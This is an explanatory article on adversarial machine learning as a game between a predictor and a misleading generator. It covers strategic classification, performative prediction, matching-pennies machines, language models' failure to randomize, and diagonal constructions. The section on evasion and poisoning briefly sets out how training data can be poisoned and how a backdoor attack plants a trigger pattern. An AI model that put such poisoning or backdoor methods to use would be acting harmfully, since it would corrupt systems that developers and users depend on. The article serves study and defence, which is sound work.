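# Adversarial Machine Learning as a Game Between a Predictor and a Generator That Misleads It

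## The predictor, the generator and the rules of their game

Adversarial machine learning is the study of prediction against an opponent. The predictor guesses a label, a next symbol or a hidden fact, and gains when the guess is right. The generator produces or alters what the predictor sees, and gains when the predictor makes a mistake that favours the generator. Either may be a person, an organisation or a computer program. Spam filtering was the field's first application, and interest grew quickly after researchers found that tiny changes to an image can make a program misjudge it. Much of the theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on others' choices.

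### When the source of the data reacts

Most machine learning starts from labelled examples, such as old loan applications marked to show who repaid. A program finds patterns in them and applies these to new cases. This works if the old and new cases come from the same source, or more technically, if they are independent draws from one probability distribution. The draws can be unlucky, and patterns in a small sample can be due to chance, but the source does not depend on the program's predictions. In the blog post *From Statistical Learning to Game-Theoretic Learning* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi summed up the usual attitude that the world is "capricious and haphazard" but is not trying to fool anyone.

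*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a source that does react. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose among applicants. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books. The old data and the pattern in them were accurate, but the school's rule destroys the pattern, and a test on the old data would not reveal this. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a Colombian welfare programme whose eligibility formula became known to local officials. Manipulation then reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

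Data also change for reasons unrelated to an opponent. Some borrowers fall ill and miss a payment, but this is random noise that a larger sample averages out. A recession raises defaults whatever formula the lender uses, and the lender can retrain on recent cases. Retraining is less reliable when borrowers learn the formula and adjust their behaviour, because they adjust again to each new formula. The data reflect this kind of response if they would have been different under a different formula.

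Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write the data's dependence on the predictor as a function D(θ), where θ is the predictor's settings and D(θ) is the distribution of data after its release. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, ordinary machine learning applies. Let ε be the most that the data can shift per unit of change in θ. Repeated retraining converges if ε is smaller than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the predictor's loss curves around its minimum and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data. Above that limit, convergence is no longer guaranteed. Even when retraining converges, the resulting predictor is only the best one for the data it produces, and a different predictor might have produced data that was easier to predict. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, periodic retraining against people who gamed the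 rule sometimes converged slowly or not at all.

People can make a forecast wrong without meaning to. For example, drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that at least one forecast will still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. A hostile generator can break this condition. If the forecast is a number from 0 to 1, and the generator answers any forecast of one half or more with 0 and any lower forecast with 1, no forecast comes true.

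### Five items that define the game

A description of the game between a predictor and a generator must state the moves open to each side, what each side knows, what each gains or loses, the cost to the generator of changing the data, and who moves first. In a compact version by Hardt and colleagues, who call the two sides Jury and Contestant, the predictor moves first and publishes a rule f, which labels every possible item x as accepted (+1) or rejected (−1). The generator sees f and may replace x with another item, Δ(x). Some versions also let the predictor decline to decide. In *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), doing so optimally never increases the predictor's loss, and it can deter manipulation when manipulation is costly enough.

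The predictor's payoff is the probability that the label it assigns to the altered item, f(Δ(x)), matches the true label of the original item, h(x). The generator's payoff is f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)), the label it obtains minus the cost of the change. Moving from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) gains the generator 2, so a generator facing rejection alters its item only if it can reach an accepted one at a cost of less than 2.

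In the basic version, both sides know the costs, the true labels and how common each item is. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) object in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that opponents in security work hide this information from each other, so neither can be assumed to know the other's payoffs. Practitioners instead grade how much the generator knows. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define these grades in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker has little or none, though it may be able to submit queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between.

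Manipulation cost can mean money, effort or the lost usefulness of the altered item, and it can also be expressed as a limit. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik allows the generator any change δ for which c(δ) ≤ ε, where ε is a budget, and acknowledges that the cost functions in common use are highly stylised. The choice of cost function affects how hard it is to find the predictor's best rule. Hardt and colleagues' main result concerns "separable" costs. Roughly, each item has a number, and the cost of changing one item into another is the increase in that number, or zero if it does not increase. The best rule is then a threshold on that number, and an efficient algorithm finds a nearly optimal rule from examples. For general costs, even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. *PAC-Learning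 for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises separable costs as unrealistic because they imply that, for any two items, changing one into the other has zero cost in at least one direction.

Björkegren and colleagues measured manipulation costs in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app recorded calls, texts and other habits, and random offers of money induced participants to change one habit at a time. The researchers assumed that cost grows with the square of the change. The appendix to a later version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, puts the coefficient at about 0.03 US cents for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. This order is plausible because receiving a call depends on someone else making it.

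The app then offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to participants whom it classed as, for instance, high earners. Standard rules performed 23% worse on average when they were disclosed, while rules that accounted for the measured difficulty of changing behaviour performed about 8% worse. Because the experimenters had invited the gaming, these figures show what people can do for a modest reward, but not how often they do it to a real lender. The participants were also less skilled at gaming the rules than the theory assumes. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that their responses varied widely even when they could see the rule, and that those who could not see it often failed to change their habits in the right direction.

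### A threshold that a faker can beat

Suppose a predictor separates genuine items from fakes by a single score. Genuine items score 6 and fakes score 3. The faker gains 2 if a fake passes and loses 1 for each unit added to its score. A designer who doesn't expect the faker to adapt will put the threshold at the midpoint, 4.5. The faker then raises the score by 1.5, passes, and has a net gain of 0.5. At a threshold of 5.5, the faker would lose 2.5 to gain 2, so the faker doesn't try.

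| Threshold | Cost of passing a fake | Faker's profit | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Genuine items and fakes |
| 5.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | Genuine items |
| 6.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | Genuine items whose owners pay 0.5 |

Any threshold above 5 and no higher than 6 keeps fakes out without rejecting honest suppliers. Thresholds of 4.5 and 5.5 both make no mistakes on old, unaltered data, so the designer has a reason to prefer 5.5 only if they know the faker's costs and gains.

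Such a safe range does not always exist. If a pass were worth 4, the faker could profitably reach any threshold below 7. The predictor would have to set its threshold at 7 or higher, and honest suppliers, whose items score 6, would each have to spend at least 1 to pass. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for what people who deserve to pass must spend to do so, and warns that this burden falls unequally on groups whose costs differ.

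### Solving the game

The threshold example is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower sees the choice and responds. The predictor leads, and its best threshold is the one that does best after the faker responds. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. With an unaltered fake, a threshold of 4.5 is not an equilibrium because the faker gains by raising the score, but a threshold of 5.5 is, because the faker would lose money by changing it and the predictor already makes no errors.

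In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. A cautious player can use minimax, choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that in two-player zero-sum games minimax leads to the same outcome as Nash equilibrium, and that linear programming, a standard method, can compute it. Neither result holds for games in general.

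The threshold game is not zero-sum. The predictor does not gain the money that the faker spends on a higher score, and both the predictor and an honest supplier benefit when a genuine item passes. Planning for the worst case would be a mistake here, because a faker willing to pay any price for an error could match the genuine score of 6, and then no threshold that admits genuine items would look safe. Dasgupta and Collins report a similar criticism from Michael Brückner and colleagues, who considered the zero-sum assumption overly pessimistic. Vorobeychik is less troubled by it. In his view, maximising error is only a stand-in for what real opponents want, and defences trained on that basis have worked against opponents with other aims.

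A player can also use a mixed strategy, which chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities. Its value may depend on what the other side sees. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin to choose between thresholds of 4.5 and 5.5. A faker who sees the result can beat the lower threshold whenever it comes up. A faker who knows only the odds would give up 1.5 for an even chance of winning 2, or 2.5 for a certain 2, and would lose on average either way. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) accordingly treats revealed and hidden draws as separate models.

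### Evasion and poisoning

The generator can alter the inputs that a finished predictor receives, which is called evasion, or the material from which the predictor learns, which is called poisoning. The faker who raises a score to 4.5 is using evasion. To see how poisoning works, suppose the designer sets the threshold halfway between the average score of items labelled genuine and the average score of items labelled fake. If the faker arranges for one in three of the "genuine" training items to be a fake with a score of 3, the genuine average falls from 6 to 5 and the threshold drops from 4.5 to 4. The faker then has to raise the score of each later fake by only 1 instead of 1.5 for it to pass.

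Poisoning also reverses the order of play, so the generator moves first. In Vorobeychik's formulation, the generator replaces the training data D with altered data D′ to maximise U(θ(D′)) − c(D, D′), where θ(D′) is the predictor that training on D′ will produce and U is its value to the generator. The generator has to work out in advance what training will produce, which makes the calculation much harder than for evasion. Some attacks alter both the training data and the input. In a backdoor attack, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

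### What counts as misleading

In this framework, a generator misleads when it changes the predictor's input without changing the true answer, causing an error that favours the generator. This definition doesn't depend on intentions. Hardt and colleagues stress that gaming may be neither dishonest nor against the rules. In their example, the books in the attic are real. Vorobeychik shows that much the same equation describes a malware author who evades a detector and a student who pays for test coaching. It also describes advice to a rejected applicant on the smallest change that would lead to acceptance.

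We therefore cannot tell from the equation alone whether anyone was misled. If coaching makes the student better at the subject, the true answer has changed and acceptance may be correct. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that the classical model assumes such improvement never happens, and drops that assumption so that gaming and real improvement can occur together. Errors that no opponent caused are also outside the subject.

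Deception usually means producing a signal in order to give another party a false belief, but one party can cause another to make an error without doing this. Someone who chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin will make an opponent guess wrong half the time, even if the opponent knows about the coin toss. An admissions officer may suspect that the books are unread and still have to apply the rule. A numerical threshold has no beliefs, although the person who relies on it does.

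The nine cases that follow were chosen to differ in who the generator is and what it can change. The generators include players of a penny-matching game, spammers, propagandists and neural networks. What they can change ranges from a single choice of heads or tails to the web pages that chatbots learn from.

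## Machines that guess a person's next choice in matching pennies

Matching pennies is one of the simplest games between a predictor and a generator. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and both reveal their choices at the same time. The predictor wins a point if the choices match, and the generator wins it if they differ. The predictor is guessing the generator's choice itself, not some other fact about which the generator can alter the evidence. Choosing heads carries no greater penalty for the generator than choosing tails. The table lists the predictor's gain first.

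| | Generator chooses heads | Generator chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor guesses heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Predictor guesses tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

### A fair coin on both sides

If the players moved in turn, whoever moved second and saw the first choice would win every round. A predictor would copy the choice, and a generator would pick the other side of the coin. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always gain by switching.

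Let p be the probability that the predictor guesses heads and q the probability that the generator chooses heads. The predictor's average gain per round is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If q is above one half, the predictor does best by always guessing heads. But then the generator does best by always choosing tails, so q would not stay above one half. Similar reasoning rules out every equilibrium except p = q = ½. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that the repeated game also has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose by a new fair coin toss each round.

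The average gain is zero if either p or q is one half. A player who chooses by flipping a fair coin therefore breaks even on average against any opponent, whether that opponent plays well or badly. To do better, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's choices and bet on it, but those bets may form a pattern too.

In a 1953 memo, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a penny-matching machine that tried to predict its opponent's choices. He wrote that it was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's", in a passage that LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* reproduces. John von Neumann was one of the game theorists who had analysed the game's equilibrium, while Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" has a player who wins by reading his opponents.

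### Two machines built from relays

Shannon's machine was a simplified version of SEER, which David Hagelbarger, a colleague at Bell Laboratories, had built from relays (electrically operated switches). In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), Hagelbarger wrote that a computer able to adjust to a changing environment might be valuable to the telephone industry, whose many customers have changing needs.

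*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules of both machines. SEER distinguishes eight situations, based on whether it won or lost the round before last, whether it then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it won or lost the last round.

For each situation, SEER stores a counter that runs from −3 to +3. After a round, the counter goes up by one if repeating the previous choice would have won and down by one if switching would have won. Because the counter can't pass these limits, a player's old habits soon stop affecting it. SEER also stores whether it won the last two times the situation came up. If it won both times, it follows the counter. If it won once, it follows the counter with probability 3/4, and if it lost both times, it chooses at random. An opponent who works out SEER's response and beats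 it twice therefore has only an even chance of winning the next time the situation comes up.

Shannon's machine needed about half as many relays. It uses the same eight situations, but from the human player's side. Each situation is defined by whether the player won or lost, then repeated or switched, then won or lost. The machine stores the player's last two responses in each situation. If both were "repeat" or both were "switch", it predicts the same again. Otherwise it chooses at random, according to the memo extract in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023). Storing two responses for each of the eight situations takes 16 bits of memory.

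Suppose a player always repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss. A game against Shannon's machine could begin like this:

| Round | Player's situation | Stored responses | Machine's guess | Player's choice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Tails (random) | Heads | Player |
| 2 | – | – | Heads (random) | Heads | Machine |
| 3 | Won, repeated, lost | None | Heads (random) | Tails | Player |
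| 4 | Lost, switched, won | None | Tails (random) | Tails | Machine |
| 5 | Won, repeated, lost | Switch | Tails (random) | Heads | Player |
| 6 | Lost, switched, won | Repeat | Heads (random) | Heads | Machine |
| 7 | Won, repeated, lost | Switch, switch | Tails (predicted) | Tails | Machine |

By round 7 the player has switched both times after the sequence "won, repeated, lost", so the machine predicts another switch and guesses correctly. The next situation, "lost, switched, lost", is new, so the machine goes back to guessing at random. Once it has recorded two switches in that situation too, a player who keeps to the habit loses every round.

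A player who knows the machine's rules can exploit them. When the two stored responses agree, the machine's guess is predictable, so the player can win by doing the opposite. The stored responses then disagree, so the machine guesses at random the next time that situation comes up, and the player can use that round to make them agree again. Someone able to keep track of all 16 bits would win about three rounds in four. Shannon may have done something like this. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) repeats the writer William Poundstone's story that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat the machine, but a review of Poundstone's book in the South China Morning Post says the machine beat "all comers".

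### What the scores show

SEER has better records. It won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%, according to Tian and colleagues. Random guessing would win about 4,898, and luck would rarely move that total by more than 100, so SEER's surplus of 320 is good evidence of a real but small edge. The combined total cannot show how many people SEER beat or whether a few very predictable players accounted for most of the surplus.

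Skill is much harder to detect in a short game than in a long one. A machine that guesses by flipping a fair coin wins 55 or more of 100 rounds about 18% of the time, so a single 55–45 result is weak evidence of skill.

Hagelbarger also reported a contest between the two machines, in which an umpire device connected them for several thousand games. Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues wrote both machines as software and ran ten games of 200 plays, recording the scores along the way:

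| Plays so far | Average score, Shannon's machine to SEER | Games in which SEER led |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.9 to 23.1 | 3 of 10 |
| 100 | 55.8 to 44.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 200 | 112.8 to 87.2 | 0 of 10 |

SEER's early leads are unsurprising because both machines guess nearly at random until they have some history. After 200 plays in each of the ten games, Shannon's machine had won 1,128 of the 2,000 plays, far more than luck would produce between equal players. The re-run supports the old result, but it does not show that Shannon's machine was better at predicting people. Each machine also made the choices that the other had to predict, so SEER may have lost partly because its own choices were easier to predict.

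Breazu and colleagues then removed the limit on memory. Their new program searches the whole game for earlier stretches that match the most recent plays and bets on what followed the longest useful match. It beat SEER by an average of 54.6 to 45.4 over 100 plays and Shannon's machine by 57.3 to 42.7. It also usually beat people, but the researchers did not publish those scores because they varied too much between people.

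Tian and colleagues ran a more careful test on people in 2019. Their program models players as reasoning in levels. At the lowest level, a player expects the opponent to repeat the last choice. At the next level, the player expects the opponent to reason that way and responds accordingly, and so on. After each round, the program updates its estimates of the player's current level and of how winning or losing changes it. It acts on the predicted choice only about 95% of the time for a given level, because some randomness makes its own play harder to predict.

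Thirty volunteers each played two games of 150 rounds, in which they chose where to dig for a treasure and the program chose where to hide it. In one game the program used its predictions, and in the other it chose at random with equal odds. The order of the games was random, and the volunteers did not know how they differed. The predicting version beat 27 of the 30 volunteers, while the average score against the random version stayed close to zero. If half of all players could beat the program, it would beat at least 27 of 30 about four times in a million. If the volunteers were a random sample of players, the 95% confidence interval for the share of players the program beats would still be wide, from about 73% to 98%.

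Beating 90% of players also takes only a small edge in each round. If the results of the rounds were independent, a program that guessed correctly 55% of the time would beat about seven in eight players over 150 rounds, and one with SEER's rate of 53.3% would beat about three in four.

These programs work because people find it hard to produce random sequences. This is easy to miss in totals. Someone who strictly alternates heads and tails chooses each half the time but is completely predictable, and a group can look balanced if half its members favour heads and half favour tails. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, reviews laboratory experiments in which group totals often came close to equilibrium while individual players departed from it. Professional tennis players and footballers taking penalties, who play similar games repeatedly for high stakes, came closer to the equilibrium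 mix.

### A guarantee against any opponent

A program that predicts volunteers' choices well can still lose to an opponent who has studied it. A deterministic predictor bases each guess only on earlier rounds, so a generator that knows its rule can work out the next guess and choose the opposite. After 1,000 rounds the predictor has made 1,000 mistakes, although at least one of "always heads" and "always tails" would have been right 500 times or more. The same method defeats any deterministic predictor that a computer can run.

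Randomness gives the predictor a way out. The exponentially weighted majority method starts with a set of N prediction rules, often called experts. These might include "always heads", "the opposite of last time" and Shannon's machine. It combines them as follows:

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. In each round, add up the weights of the rules that predict heads, and guess heads with a probability equal to their share of the total weight.
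3. When the generator's choice is known, multiply the weight of each rule that was wrong by e^(−η), and leave the other weights unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The number η sets how much each mistake reduces a rule's weight. For a game of T rounds with N rules, a good value is η = √(8 ln N / T). With 8 rules and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.129, so each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 12%. If five of the eight rules predict heads in the first round, the method guesses heads with probability 62.5%. If the person chooses tails and the same five rules predict heads again in the next round, that probability falls to about 59%.

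The method's regret is how many more mistakes it makes than the best single rule in the set. On average, this is at most √((T ln N)/2), whatever the generator does. To see why, let m be the probability of a mistake in a given round, which is the share of the weight on rules that are wrong. The total weight then shrinks by a factor of 1 − m(1 − e^(−η)), and a standard inequality puts this at no more than e^(−ηm + η²/8). So if the method expects many mistakes, the total weight must become small. But it cannot fall below the weight of the best rule, which is e^(−ηL) if that rule makes L mistakes. Combining these facts over T rounds gives:

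Expected mistakes ≤ L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The value of η above makes the last two terms equal, and together they come to √((T ln N)/2). With 8 rules and 1,000 rounds, this is about 32 extra mistakes. Even a million rules would raise the bound only to about 83. The bound also grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so it is a smaller share of the rounds in a longer game. Over 100,000 rounds with 8 rules, it is about 322 mistakes, or 0.3% of the rounds.

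The guarantee holds even if the generator knows the rules, their weights and every earlier guess, as long as it does not see the current round's random draw before choosing. If it did, it could always choose the opposite of the predictor's guess.

A method with low regret can still make many mistakes, because it is compared only with the rules it was given. If the best rule is wrong in 450 rounds out of 1,000, the guarantee allows about 482 mistakes. Against a fair coin, any method averages 500 mistakes, whatever its rules are. The luckiest of eight rules whose guesses are unrelated will typically make about 478, so the method has a regret of about 22 even though there was no pattern to find. The comparison also uses the choices the generator actually made, but a generator that reacts to guesses might have chosen differently if the predictor had followed one of the rules from the start.

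*Mind Reader* describes a penny-matching program that Satat built on this principle for a university course. The program combines 26 rules. Some look for a preference for one side or for repeating patterns, and others extend Shannon's and Hagelbarger's ideas to longer memories. Satat tested it in a race to 500 points against a computer that chose at random. The game lasted 997 of a possible 999 rounds, the program was wrong half the time, and no rule gained a lasting advantage.

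### Language models as players

Language models can fail to choose randomly when asked, even though they produce text by sampling from probabilities. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and collected 100 separate answers at each setting. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. All eight behaved roughly this way. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature, a setting that makes sampling more varied, to its maximum had almost no effect. With 100 answers, sampling error is only about ten percentage points, which is far too small to explain the result.

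Yang and Zhang also gave five models a version of matching pennies in which heads carried higher stakes than tails. The models could work out the correct mixed strategy but did not play it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again chose the option they should have played only slightly more often, while the other three followed less regular patterns that were also wrong.

Those models are now old, but Foster found the same weakness in six newer ones in November 2026. They included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are not their makers' strongest models. Foster used a game in which the matching player's prize for one winning combination is k times a base amount. Raising k makes the matching player's option in that combination, called Top, more tempting. The matching player should still choose Top half the time, because the equilibrium has to leave the opponent with nothing to gain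 by favouring either option, and the opponent's prizes have not changed. At k = 8, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned before answering. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of people chose Top.

At k = 2, where neither option was more tempting, the models' choices were close to half and half overall because Foster had varied the order of the options. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, chose the option listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. In a sample of its replies to the games with larger prizes, it computed the equilibrium and then argued for a single choice. In one reply, it described the equilibrium strategy as a coin flip and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

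Foster also asked the models to follow a stated probability over ten decisions while showing them their earlier choices. With a target of one half, five of the six models chose each option about half the time, but they switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences. People who try to look random also tend to leave patterns, and the models' frequent switching is simple enough for Shannon's machine to learn.

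When the task stated the probabilities, a random-number tool cut the models' average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In matching pennies, the models could choose whether to use the tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it almost every time and GPT-6 Luna used it in 85% of decisions with the larger prizes, and Foster found no statistically clear way to profit from either. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of those decisions.

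To measure how much an opponent could gain from this predictability, Foster used half of each model's replies to choose the best response and the other half to test it. An opponent could earn an estimated 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against the other four models, even though those models had the tool. Each decision took place in a new conversation, so these figures apply to an opponent who has studied many copies of a model. Foster did not test whether an opponent could learn the same patterns during play, as SEER and Shannon's machine did with people.

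## Sequences computed to defeat their predictor

A generator that can run a copy of a deterministic predictor can always output the opposite of the predictor's next guess, as in matching pennies. Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction, after Georg Cantor's method of changing each entry along the diagonal of a table to make a row that the table does not contain. Here the players are programs, the bits 1 and 0 replace heads and tails, and the game never ends. In this setting, one can prove which side wins, and the result depends mainly on how much computing each side can do.

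### The opposite bit each time

Consider a predictor that guesses the more common bit so far, or 0 if there is a tie. The generator runs it and reverses each answer:

| Round | Bits so far | Predictor's guess | Generator's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 10101 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor is wrong every time, although the sequence alternates. Another predictor, which starts with 0 and then guesses the opposite of the last bit, would be right from the second bit on. But the same construction defeats that predictor with 111111, which the majority rule would get right after one mistake.

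Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it is always wrong. Legg defines a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, so no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction does, but it is not computable.

The program that defeats a predictor is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it only adds a step that reverses each prediction. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. Legg also showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can produce must be at least roughly n bits long, even with unlimited time and memory.

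A predictor that randomizes its guesses can still be defeated. The generator can simulate the predictor to estimate whether 0 or 1 is its more likely next guess, and then output the other bit. The predictor will then be right at most about half the time, which it could match by flipping a fair coin.

### Learning everything within a time limit

The picture changes if the generator has a limited time to compute each bit. Suppose it must write the nth bit within 2^n steps, at least from some point on. Legg gives one predictor that learns every such sequence. After seeing n bits, it does the following:

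1. Run every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps.
2. Keep the programs whose output starts with the n bits seen so far and continues for at least one more.
3. Take the first of these in a fixed order, with shorter programs first, and guess its next bit.

The generator's own program eventually joins the list and stays there. A different program earlier in the order causes a mistake only if it gives the wrong next bit, and it is then removed for good. Only a finite number of programs come earlier, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. The same method works with any computable time limit in place of 2^n.

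This does not contradict the diagonal construction. A generator could still defeat the predictor by running it and reversing its guesses, but the predictor is so slow that this would take longer than the limit allows. After six bits, the predictor must run 127 programs for up to 128 steps each, or up to 16,256 steps in total. After 200 bits, the total passes 10^120 steps, which is the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of the maximum number of operations the universe could have performed so far.

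Hibbard pointed out in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) that 2^n also exceeds Lloyd's figure once n is above 400, so nothing in the universe could break the time limit for long. He concluded that Legg's predictor could learn any sequence the universe can produce, but that nobody could build it.

### When the generator sees the guesses

Hibbard's paper turns this into a game between two programs. The generator, which Hibbard calls an evader, receives all the predictor's earlier guesses, and the predictor receives all the generator's earlier bits. They output each new bit at the same time. Both programs are deterministic and must always give an answer.

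The predictor now has to work out how each possible generator would have reacted to the guesses the predictor made. *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) gives a version in which each player has a fixed number of internal states to serve as memory. A generator with one state can respond only to the last guess, so it must always output 0, always output 1, copy the last guess or reverse it. Suppose the predictor considers these options in that order and the generator reverses. Before the first round, both treat the last guess as 0.

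| Round | Last guess | Candidates left | Predictor's guess | Generator's bit | Candidates that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All four | 0 | 1 | Always 0, copy |
| 2 | 0 | Always 1, reverse | 1 | 1 | None |
| 3 | 1 | Always 1, reverse | 1 | 0 | Always 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Reverse | 0 | 0 | None |

From the fourth round, the predictor is always right. But the list of candidates grows very quickly with the number of states. Generators with ten states have about 10^27 possible descriptions, although many of these behave identically. If the predictor followed a majority vote of the remaining candidates, each mistake would remove at least half of them, so it would make at most 89 mistakes. It would still have to simulate the whole list at the start.

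The general proof combines this process of elimination with Legg's growing list of programs. For any computable time limit, there is a predictor that eventually wins every round against every generator within the limit. Reversing that predictor's output produces a generator that eventually wins every round against every predictor within the limit. These two results are consistent because both winners need more time than the limit, so neither is among the opponents the other can beat.

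*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) corrected a small error in the definition of the limit on a generator's running time. That time can depend on the guesses the generator receives, so the limit has to apply to the slowest case.

This theorem applies to pseudo-random programs because they produce random-looking bits by a fixed calculation. An opponent with enough computing power can find that calculation and win. The theorem does not apply to a player that tosses a fair coin in each round, which wins half the rounds on average against any opponent.

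### How far this is an arms race

Hibbard concluded that the game is an arms race in computing resources. The proof supports this only when the difference in resources is enormous. The winner has to run about 2^n programs, each for as long as its opponent may take, so the proof doesn't show that a player with twice or even a thousand times the opponent's computing time would win.

Hibbard used software experiments to test smaller players. Two programs recorded each other's behaviour in lookup tables, whose size represented computing resources. In the standard set-up, the tables started at the same size, then grew or shrank as their programs won or lost rounds. Occasional random choices kept the runs from all turning out the same way. Over a broad range of settings, one program eventually gained all the resources and kept them. When Hibbard made random choices more frequent, neither program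 could keep all the resources.

Hibbard reported these results without win rates or numbers of runs. One side could also have ended up with everything by chance. If two people repeatedly toss a fair coin and the loser pays the winner a pound each time, one of them will eventually have all the money. The fact that the winner kept the resources is better evidence that table size mattered. If table size made no difference, the losing side should have won some of them back, as apparently happened when there were more random choices.

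The penny-matching machines are a small-scale counterexample. Shannon's machine beat SEER with about half as many relays, although a later program with unlimited memory beat both. The method matters as well as the memory. Hibbard allows for this by counting an algorithm's quality as a resource, but then almost any victory could be credited to greater resources.

Hibbard also suggested that this arms race was "one reasonable explanation" for rising income inequality since the information economy began. Two programs with lookup tables are very weak evidence for that. People in financial markets and politics do compete at prediction, but they can also trade, form alliances or gain from the same outcome.

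In the 2011 paper, Hibbard used the game to measure intelligence. A predictor's score is the largest m for which it learns to predict every generator with up to m states, along with the number of rounds it needs to do so. The predictor in the example with four candidates scores 1 and needs three rounds. It does not score 2, because it never learns to predict a generator that alternates between 1 and 0 whatever the guesses are. Hibbard wanted to avoid two features of an earlier measure by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which gave most credit for performance in simple environments and allowed no time for learning.

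The new measure also has a drawback, because a predictor that never stops making mistakes scores zero even if it makes only one in every million rounds. Hibbard suggested relaxing the test to require only a certain proportion of correct guesses.

Another version replaces the number of states with a series of increasing time limits. Alexander and Hibbard proved that no program can compute the score in this version. For any program M, they built a predictor that guesses 1 while M is running and switches to a better method if M finishes. A program that could compute scores could then determine whether M ever finishes by comparing this predictor's score with that of "always 1". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

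### Scriven's argument about people

*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces the game to an argument about human behaviour. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considered a person whose main aim is to prove a prediction wrong. If the person chose at random among n options, the predictor would have a 1 in n chance of being right. Scriven thought the person could do better by repeating the predictor's calculation and then choosing an option other than the one predicted.

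The argument assumes that the person knows what information the predictor has and can finish the calculation before choosing. Suppose the information implies that the person will turn left. The person works this out and turns right. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret might help an election forecaster, but it doesn't help here because the person can calculate the prediction. Predicting the opposite of the first answer doesn't help either, because the person repeats the whole calculation, including any reversals.

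Scriven compared the result with Gödel's theorem, which shows that certain mathematical systems always contain statements they cannot prove, even when strengthened. Learning more about a person makes new predictions possible, but if the person learns the same things, some choices remain unpredictable. Scriven added that the argument also applies to computers, since it is easy to program one to contradict predictions.

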